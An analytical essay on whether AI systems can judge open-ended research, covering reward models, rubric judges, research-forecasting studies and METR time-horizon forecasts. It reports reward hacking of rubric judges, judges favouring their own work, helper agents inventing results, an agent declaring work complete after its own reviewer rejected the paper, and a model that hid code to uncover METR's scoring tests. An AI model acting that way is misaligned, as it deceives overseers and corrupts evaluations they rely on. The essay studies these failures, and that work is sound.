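Checking a proof can take months, but mathematicians usually end up agreeing on whether it is correct. Reviewers of machine-learning research agree much less often. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, had two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

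Such verdicts depend partly on who happened to review each paper, so an assessor trained on them learns partly from chance. Other labels come late, and an early verdict can be misleading. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a study in which experts rated research ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people. When researchers later carried out ideas from that study, the models' advantage disappeared.

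People judge writing and design mainly by whether they like the result, and different people want different things. A philosophical argument may never have a test that everyone accepts. Much of Harth's type B reasoning also lacks an agreed test, so his forecast depends heavily on whether engineers can find a substitute for the answer key.

### Preferences, citations and checklists

A common substitute is human preference. People compare two responses to the same request, and a reward model learns to give the one they prefer a higher score. In the usual formula, the probability that someone prefers response A to response B depends on the difference between their scores:

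$$P(A\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time.

A reader can tell in a few minutes which of two research proposals is clearer, but not which experiment would work, so a reward model trained on readers' choices learns to give clear proposals high scores whether or not the idea is sound. A model trained to raise these scores can learn to exploit them, as happened with the mathematics judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which a reward model's scores rose while the quality of the responses fell.

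Citations are another substitute for an answer key, and there are millions of them. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a model to read the titles and abstracts of two papers and predict which one other researchers cited more. It then uses that model's scores as the reward for training a second model to propose research ideas. But citations take years to accumulate, and a paper can attract them because its topic is fashionable. A judge trained this way learns to predict what researchers pay attention to, which only partly overlaps with what is true or useful.

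*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) breaks the judgement into a checklist, or rubric, written for each request. A language model decides whether a response $y$ to request $x$ meets each criterion $c_j$, and the reward adds up the results:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)$$

Each $c_j$ is 1 or 0, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 0.5 for advising emergency care, 0.3 for asking about other symptoms and 0.2 for not recommending a drug. A response that meets the first and last criteria scores 0.7. Training with an answer key is a special case in which the only criterion is whether the answer matches the key.

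It is easier to judge whether work meets narrow criteria than to judge its overall quality, but choosing the criteria may be the hardest part. For example, a rubric for research plans could require a clear hypothesis and a control group, but a pointless study can have both.

The model that applies the rubric also has biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes its score $J$ as a sum:

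$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's actual quality, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases, such as favoring long or flattering responses, and $\epsilon$ is random noise. The noise tends to cancel out over many responses, but the biases shift the score in the same direction every time, so training can exploit them.

### Models that judge their own work and other people's proposals

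One of the judge's biases, also seen in mathematics, is a preference for its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether objective criteria remove this preference in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They used instructions and programming tasks for which a program could check every criterion, so they knew when a judge was wrong. When a response failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to mark the criterion as met if they had written the response themselves. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 20% of other models' failures would pass more than 30% of its own.

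On a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, this preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. If developers use a model to judge the outputs that train its successor, the bias could carry over.

Judging research proposals seems difficult for a model even when it didn't write them. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 1,099 machine-learning proposals from conference submissions and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. According to Kanke, language models asked to judge the proposals were strongly biased towards approval.

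In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared proposals for AI safety research. They discussed their disagreements before settling on scores, and the test kept only labels they were highly confident in. Even so, the estimated agreement between researchers was only 77%, well below the 90% between experts who graded proofs. Anthropic's model Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

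### Predicting which research idea will work

Some research judgements eventually get a clear label because somebody runs the experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict which idea had done better on most of the reported benchmarks, and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

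Without the training, GPT-4.1 and reasoning models such as o3 scored around 50%, even with the search tool. Wen and colleagues asked every question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted conflicting answers as wrong. A coin flip each time would score 25%, so 50% may include some skill, although they call it random guessing.

The researchers also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 pairs, with five experts judging each pair. The experts' majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the trained system. This is weak evidence that the system judges better than a researcher who thinks hard about an idea, because the difference is only seven pairs and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each judgement. The result does suggest that people also find it hard to pick the more successful idea.

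A much smaller model can also learn the task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained one with 8 billion parameters on results from public leaderboards. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. The main test used ideas from the same years as the training ideas, which makes it easier than predicting future research. But Mule and colleagues report that the skill also carried over to newer results in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties.

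In both studies, the best judges gave a verdict without writing out their reasons. Among Mule and colleagues' models that reasoned first, the best scored 71.35%. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, its accuracy fell to about 48%, perhaps because that reasoning was poor. These models learned something closer to an experienced researcher's hunch than to the slow, deliberate assessment Harth describes.

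### Choosing which experiments to run

A researcher also has to decide what to try next and what to conclude from each result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated these decisions from programming. The model being tested described experiments and interpreted the results, while another model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The eight tasks included choosing training data for language models, and each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor.

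Twenty-four experts worked on the same tasks under the same conditions, with at least two experts per task, and the best attempt at each task became the baseline. The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the baseline's computing time divided by the model's time to reach the same score, so a model that needs 10 hours to match an expert's 20 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

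Final scores relative to the experts improved more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months. These tasks also gave quick and reliable feedback, so a model could often find out whether an idea worked by trying it.

Some of the judgements within these runs were still poor. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much the score varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could easily mistake luck for progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model's accuracy was about halfway between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the highest accuracy that random variation allowed. On the current trend, models would be 90% of the way by October 2030.

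The researchers also looked for inventions, which are closer to Harth's type C. None of 540 submissions by models contained a structural component new to the literature. But none of the experts' submissions did either, so we can't tell from these tasks whether models are worse than people at inventing.

Kanke gave models more freedom by asking them to propose their own experiments. Six models, working alone and in teams, read seven recent papers on language technology. For each paper they proposed five small experiments, estimated the chance that each would meet a target they had set, and ranked them. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results.

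In 38% of cases, the proposing agents' first choice was the experiment the judges valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing whichever experiment they had written first would have done about as well. The agents tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly that order.

Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment met its target, 0 if not), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, against 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often experiments on the other papers succeeded. But a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals forecast about equally well, so the agents gained no measurable advantage from also searching the literature and reading the paper's code. All the judgements of quality came from models,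 so the study can't show how human researchers would compare.

### Two research projects that the original authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents whole research questions from two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own use of the model and a separate budget for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded its work as if reviewing for NeurIPS.

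The agents handled the engineering. They repaired faults in rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The authors also found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but they scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The most serious errors of judgement came early. The personas agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on the first after five. The other agent dropped six approaches within 14 hours because they failed in small tests, then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents needed a good value function, a way to estimate which unfinished approaches deserved more work.

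Judging the finished drafts went better. The agents could ask for a review from a copy of the model that saw only the paper, and it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the authors later raised, although its criticism was usually milder and mixed the most damaging faults with minor ones. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to an outside AI reviewer that had recommended accepting early drafts.

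Kirgis and colleagues think this indicates that models are better at verifying research than generating it. If so, the reviews could serve as a training signal, and Harth would be wrong about which is harder for this kind of work. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, and we don't know whether this one would have recognised a good paper.

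When the researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw most of the same failures. But the evidence covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked judgement, creativity or a willingness to abandon their first approach.

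### Agents' estimates of their own success

An agent working alone also has to judge whether it can do a task and when it has finished. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated how many it would solve.

If a model overestimated its chances by the same amount on every task, a developer could subtract the excess. Estimates that don't separate the tasks a model can do from those it can't are harder to correct. Barkan and colleagues measured this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen success had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Most models scored above 0.5, the level expected by chance, but newer and larger ones generally did no better than older ones. Claude models did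 improve, though most of them still scored below several models from OpenAI and Meta.

In a second experiment, models were offered nine programming contracts, one after another, and could accept or decline each. They gained a dollar for each success and lost one for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began declining about half of the contracts. Its profits rose, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly all of the contracts and made almost nothing. The models' choices were roughly sensible given their own estimates of their chances of success, so the losses came mainly from bad estimates.

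The researchers expected estimates to improve during longer tasks, as the models learned more about the problem. They asked ten models to fix faults in real software projects and to give a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, because their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they would eventually fail. Most OpenAI models got somewhat better at telling successes from failures. Models trained to reason at length were no better than the others.

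The newest models in these experiments were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Kanke's results from October 2026 are more mixed. Four of the six models overestimated how often their experiments would meet their targets, while the other two, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, underestimated it. But the models were forecasting the results of experiments that another agent would run, which is different from judging their own work.

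Agents also sometimes report work inaccurately or stop too soon. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which helper agents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught all five. But one main agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Companies have much more data on such failures than outside researchers do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes how models contribute to research inside the company. OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern, which it defined as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under ..." (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Its goal for March 2028 is still a system that sets its own research questions.

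According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, over the previous six months more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was only a small part of what the agents did. We can't tell how many interventions corrected bad judgement, since a person might also step in to grant access or change the goal. The figure leaves out failed tasks, and The Rundown AI, a newsletter, adds that OpenAI's success charts exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, where an assessor would be most useful.

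### Does judgement carry over from checkable tasks?

If judgement learned on problems with an answer key carried over to problems without one, developers wouldn't need to solve the labelling problem first. The closest measurement comes from Jaffe and Sherburn, who hid the scoring method on four of their tasks. The models knew that a score existed, but they couldn't see it or learn how it worked. These are the compute multipliers for an older and a newer Claude model on the same four tasks:

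| Model | Scoring visible | Scoring hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score roughly halved both models' multipliers, but the newer model kept its lead. Its multiplier was 8 times the older model's with the score visible and about 9.5 times with it hidden. So whatever improved between the two models also helped without an answer key. With only four tasks, the uncertainty is large, and neither drop was statistically significant.

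In almost every run, both models built their own tests to estimate the hidden score. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets similar to what it guessed the hidden ones were. Building such tests is a valuable kind of judgement, and many research problems allow it. It helps less in philosophy, where there is no hidden score to estimate.

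The comparison also can't show which training made Opus 5.0 better, because Anthropic may have trained it on open-ended work too. A cleaner experiment would train a copy of a model only on checkable problems and measure its judgement of research proposals before and after. Developers may prefer to combine the two kinds of training anyway. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a method that used answer keys for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and did better than either reward alone. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that taste doesn't yet generalise well from one domain to another.

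People also learn research judgement from very little feedback. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study had written an average of about 19 papers, while GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 labelled pairs. Researchers learn from reading and from colleagues too, but few see thousands of their own choices succeed or fail. If people can become good judges from so little feedback, a lack of labels doesn't rule out a language model doing the same, although it may need far more examples.

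It is less clear how good people become, since the experts' majority vote was no better than a coin flip. *SciPredict* (2026) found something similar with 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Experts predicted about 20% of the results correctly, and models between 14% and 26%. But the experts could tell which of their predictions to trust and when they needed to run the experiment instead. Their accuracy was about 5% on the experiments they considered least predictable and about 80% on the most predictable.

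## What reliable judgement means for long tasks and for forecasts of general capability

If each step has a 2% chance of being wrong and one wrong step spoils the result, a chain of 34 steps has about a 50% chance of being right (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.5).

An assessor that checks every step can make the chain much longer. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's error rate and $f$ the assessor's false acceptance rate. If the assessor accepts every right step and the model redoes whatever it rejects, the share of accepted steps that are wrong is

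$$q=\frac{\varepsilon f}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon f}$$

and the number of steps a chain survives with even odds is about

$$n\approx\frac{\ln 2}{q}$$

If the error rate is 2%, an assessor that catches 90% of errors raises $n$ from 34 to about 340, and one that catches 99% raises it to about 3,400.

Halving the share of missed errors roughly doubles the length of the chain, so if developers cut missed errors by the same percentage every year, the length grows exponentially. Harth expected much slower growth, perhaps one more reliable step every N months. In this calculation, that would mean judgement improves by a smaller percentage with each added step. Going from 34 steps to 35 takes a 3% cut in missed errors, but going from 340 to 341 takes only 0.3%.

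The calculation assumes that the assessor never rejects a right step, but a few such rejections would change the result little. If it rejects 10% of right steps, the chain shortens from 340 steps to about 306, and the model has to make about 11% more attempts. The benefit disappears only if the assessor rejects right steps as often as wrong ones. Rejecting 90% of both would leave the chain at 34 steps.

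The assumption that errors are independent matters far more. Suppose the assessor can never see 5% of the errors, perhaps because it shares the misconception that caused them:

| Visible errors caught | Steps with no blind spot | Steps with a 5% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 340 | 235 |
| 99% | 3,400 | 570 |
| 99.9% | 34,000 | 670 |

With the blind spot, the chain cannot get past about 680 steps, however much the checker improves on the visible errors. This worry is realistic for a model that checks its own work, since models accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. But real work is more forgiving than the calculation in one respect, because a programmer who finds a mistake two days later can usually go back and fix it.

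### Whether success falls with length as predicted

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives models software tasks that people have also done and estimates each model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, applied the arithmetic of compounding errors to METR's early results in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, so its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. This fitted the data fairly well. People's success rate fell more slowly on long tasks, and Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

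Newer data fit the half-life model less well. The model assumes a constant failure rate, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. OpenAI estimated that by October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. From that, the model predicts about 21% for tasks of four to eight hours, but the agents achieved 35%. In March they succeeded at 23% of the shorter tasks and 13% of the longer ones, where the model predicts 5%.

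The half-life model also implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, so its 80% horizon would be nearly four hours. But *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), a LessWrong post about the start of April, put the 80% horizon of the best public models at a bit over an hour.

In both comparisons, success falls with task length more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. Agents fail more often than predicted on short tasks and less often on long ones. This would happen if many failures had causes other than length, such as a kind of work that the model does badly or can't check. OpenAI's agents, for example, succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for running finished models. People may also give agents only the long tasks that seem suitable,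 which would raise the success rate on long tasks.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the other assumption, that one error doesn't affect the next. The researchers gave models the plan and the facts they needed, so the models only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Larger models kept this up for many more steps, even when smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single step. But accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Making models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before each answer did. The simple formula therefore overestimates how well models that answer at once will do on long tasks.

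### Scoring the forecasts of 2025

One critic of Harth's essay proposed using time horizons to judge who was right. In February 2025, the critic estimated models' time horizons at about 30 minutes in mathematics and an hour in software, and assumed they would double every six months, a rate the critic considered conservative. On that assumption, models would reach 64 hours in mathematics after seven doublings, around August 2028, and in software half a year earlier.

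Harth replied in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* that it was implausible for horizons to double over any fixed period. But he expected them to grow somewhat faster than the number of steps, because people take more than twice as long to complete twice as many steps.

METR's software results since then are well ahead of the critic's forecast:

| Model | Date | METR's 50% horizon | Critic's forecast for software |
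|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 4 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 4.5 hours |

The first figure comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and the last from its online tracker. The horizon grew twelvefold in the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, or about 3.6 doublings, while the critic expected two.

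The recent estimates are very uncertain. As Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains, METR had only 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR often had to guess how long people would need for the longest tasks, and its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

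METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks, so the figure for Mythos Preview is only a lower bound. In March 2026 it also corrected its statistical method, which lowered estimates for recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of one doubling. Even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 amounts to 2.4 doublings in a year, so a slower forecast doesn't fit the results even allowing for these uncertainties.

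Cheating is a more awkward problem, because automatic scoring measures ability only if the model can't access the scorer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon therefore depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts.

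Harth's forecast is harder to score because he never said how many months N stood for. If N were one, models would have gone from the four steps he credited them with to 16 in a year, and four times as many steps might well take a person twelve times as long. But at a steady rate, each doubling takes longer than the last. Going from 4 steps to 8 takes 4N months, and from 8 to 16 takes 8N.

The opposite has happened so far. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of companies' compute spending. Harth allowed two to three years, until sometime between early 2027 and early 2028, to find out whether sequential reasoning was a single trick. The evidence so far clearly favours the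 critic, but that period has not ended.

The critic's stricter test was 70% success on eight-hour software tasks within three to five years. METR estimates horizons by fitting a logistic curve to success rates. Such a curve, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, gives a 70% horizon of a little under three hours. So models hadn't passed by early 2026, but their 70% horizon had to double only about one and a half more times, and at least two years remained.

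METR has no comparable series for mathematics. Models have solved open problems on which people had spent far more than 64 hours, but those are the successes among many attempts, whereas a 50% horizon requires a model to solve half of all problems of that length.

### Horizons shrink as checking gets harder

All of these horizons come from tasks with an answer key, so they measure Harth's type A reasoning and provide little evidence about types B and C. METR acknowledges this limitation, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and ordinary work. Automatic scoring makes the tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. The tasks involve no other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalise mistakes. When a task doesn't penalise mistakes, a model can recover from almost any it notices in the chain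 of steps.

Witkin concludes that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace much human work. That goes too far, since writing software is itself a large part of human work, but the numbers do depend enormously on how easy the work is to check. Estimates from early 2026 show how much:

| Kind of work | Task length at 50% success | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software that is cheap to check and needs no new ideas | A month to several years | Redwood Research's tentative judgement |
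| METR's software tasks | About 12 hours | Measurement, Opus 4.6 |
| Typical engineering inside Anthropic | About 5 hours | Guess in *My picture of the present in AI* |

(For the last row, the guess is that the model does better work than a company engineer half of the time.)

The Redwood Research post's author had expected horizons on easily checked software to be about four times METR's figures, but now thinks they are about 20 times as long and that more than 100 times is plausible. In the author's trials, agents completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on very large software projects. On a hard AI research problem that was also easy to check, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue.

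Redwood Research attributes the long horizons to how the agents work. An agent writes a set of tests, then keeps improving its program against them until its budget runs out. It may make bad decisions, but the tests expose many of them, and different agents can write tests to catch one another's oversights.

An easy check therefore helps both during training and while the model works. The post compares tasks the model can check for itself, tasks only the developer can check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. It estimates that most of the loss in performance occurs between the first two groups. If that is right, rewarding correct answers during training is worth much less than giving the model a way to recognise them as it works. This is one researcher's impression, but it is the most direct support for Harth's emphasis on assessment, and it comes from someone who expects general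 capability much sooner than he does.

Company data also show shorter horizons on real work. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on close to 50% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, months after METR had estimated Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from OpenAI and Google contradict forecasts that extend METR's trend. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. OpenAI's agents are still improving quickly at this work, and in seven months their success rates doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones.

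In November 2026 METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adding much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

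The philosophical task is unusually close to what Harth meant by type B reasoning. METR (2026) had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, so researchers may soon be able to track this ability across models. They would need several rounds of results to tell whether judgement is catching up, though one round can show that it is behind.

### Where judgement enters the forecasts

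Estimates of how long a task AI must be able to handle before it can replace programmers differ by a factor of thousands. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, extends METR's trend until AI can fully automate coding. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, set the required horizon at 125 years. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* suggests that agents able to complete 80-hour tasks consistently might be enough, at least for many projects. At 2,000 working hours a year, and starting from 16 hours, Lifland's figure is about 14 doublings away and the 80-hour figure a little over two. If horizons double every four months, reaching Lifland's figure would take about four and a half years, and reaching 80 hours about nine months.

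The shorter requirement depends on splitting large projects into pieces. Few software projects are a single year-long task, and a team of agents could work on many pieces at once, but somebody has to divide the project well. Planned Obsolescence guesses that dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months by itself. Harth thought working out how to break up a task is usually the hardest part.

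Forecasters also disagree about whether doublings will keep taking the same time. A member of the AI Futures Project gave readers a simple reason to expect them to speed up. Suppose the quality of work rises in a straight line with the time spent on it. The AI starts with a lead $L$ over a person, but its work improves at a slower rate, $s_{\text{AI}}$ instead of $s_{\text{human}}$. The person catches up after

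$$t=\frac{L}{s_{\text{human}}-s_{\text{AI}}}$$

With a lead of 10 and a human rate of 1, the horizon is 20 if the AI's rate is 0.5, 100 if it is 0.9, and 1,000 if it is 0.99. Once the AI improves its work as fast as a person does, the horizon is infinite. The AI's rate depends in large part on its judgement, because an agent that can't tell good changes from bad ones gains little from extra time.

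One reader, a physicist, objected that nobody's work improves in a straight line forever. Extra computing time usually brings smaller and smaller gains, and eventually none. But another of METR's experiments does match the pattern of an AI starting ahead and then falling behind.

The experiment compares how much people and agents spend to speed up the training of a small language model. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people spend very roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement. METR let each of six models spend up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were random noise. Agents achieved more than people for the same money only on budgets below $3,300, and some models didn't do so at any budget.

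After coding, the AI Futures model has to estimate when AI will match people's research taste, their skill at choosing experiments and interpreting the results. A small change in this parameter can shift the forecast dates a lot, because better taste speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop. If better choices of experiment slightly outweigh the growing difficulty of the research, so that each generation takes 80% as long as the one before, five generations take about 40 months. If the growing difficulty outweighs the better choices, so that each generation takes 25% longer than the one before, five generations take about 98 months.

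Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data. Its main finding, as Rodriguez summarises it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

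Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only abilities that are easy to measure. It is good evidence that progress can accelerate while models' judgement is still weak, but we can't use it to determine whether judgement is accelerating too.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It similarly warns that its evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

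### A pessimist and a lost bet

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, argued for slow progress soon after Harth did. In *A Bear Case* (March 2025), he predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise meaningfully beyond domains where answers are easy to verify. He thought language models seemed clever at open-ended work mainly because people picked out their good suggestions, and that without this help the models would choose the obviously right ideas no more often than chance. He expected general AI to need a different approach, probably 5 to 15 years away.

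His forecast about agents has held up poorly. He wrote that software agents break down when a program becomes complex enough, and that they were no better at staying on task than in the days of GPT-3.5. A year later, Redwood Research's agents were doing months of work on large programs. His claim about choosing ideas fits the untrained models that Wen and colleagues tested, but training, which required no new approach to AI, brought one of them to 77% on pairs of research ideas.

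Ruthenis said that if AI solved mathematics, which he didn't expect, he wouldn't know what would follow, and the rest of his predictions might fail. Models haven't solved mathematics, but the proofs of 2026 bring them much closer to doing so than he thought likely. His central claim, that the gains won't spread to work that is hard to check, is still open.

He has also argued that an AI able to pick the best ideas reliably from a large number would already be general AI, since people would have nothing left to contribute. If so, forecasters shouldn't expect reliable judgement much before general AI. The trained system in Wen and colleagues' study suggests that the ability comes in degrees, but its 77% accuracy on pairs of ideas is far from reliable. In a knockout tournament among 1,024 ideas, a judge with a 77% chance of being right in each match would pick the best idea only about 7% of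 the time, because that idea would have to win ten rounds.

Ruthenis said he would change his mind if a system solved ever harder research problems as it got more time to think, gained more from thinking longer than from running many copies at once, and needed little extra human attention. This is a sensible test of whether a system can judge its own reasoning, because thinking longer helps only if the system can detect its own mistakes, while running many copies can succeed just by producing many candidate answers to check against an answer key.

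Cole Wyeth, an AI theorist, bet money on a similar view. In 2025 he suspected that much of the apparent progress came from models fitted too closely to benchmarks, and he expected this to show up in METR's measurements before time horizons reached eight hours. After METR published its estimate for Opus 4.6, he conceded the bet to Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. He wrote that he now considered very short timelines more likely than not, and that METR's number was only part of the reason.

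Wyeth had already admitted that he had underestimated how far reasoning models could go and how well reinforcement learning would work. At the time, he also noted that language models had produced no very convincing original insights, and he thought his earlier scepticism might still turn out right. His bet was about tasks with an answer key, so losing it refuted his doubts about those tasks but not his doubt about original insights.

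### Dates under different assumptions

Ten years of a smart person's work, which is Harth's standard for general AI, comes to 20,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. A rough calculation shows when a 50% horizon would reach this length, depending on how judgement develops:

| Assumption about judgement | Starting point | Doubling time | 20,000 hours reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| It improves along with production | 16 hours, March 2026 | 4 months | Mid-2029 |
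| The same, at METR's older estimate of the pace | 16 hours, March 2026 | 7 months | Early 2032 |
| It needs its own training and improves more slowly | 5 hours, April 2026 | 8 to 12 months | 2034 to 2038 |
| It stalls without an answer key | None | None | No date |

If the ability to judge reasoning improves along with the ability to produce it, Harth's forecast of more than ten years from early 2025 is too long, even at the older, slower pace. This row has the best supporting data, but all of it comes from tasks that a program can score. It also requires trends to continue for another ten doublings, into task lengths that METR can't yet measure.

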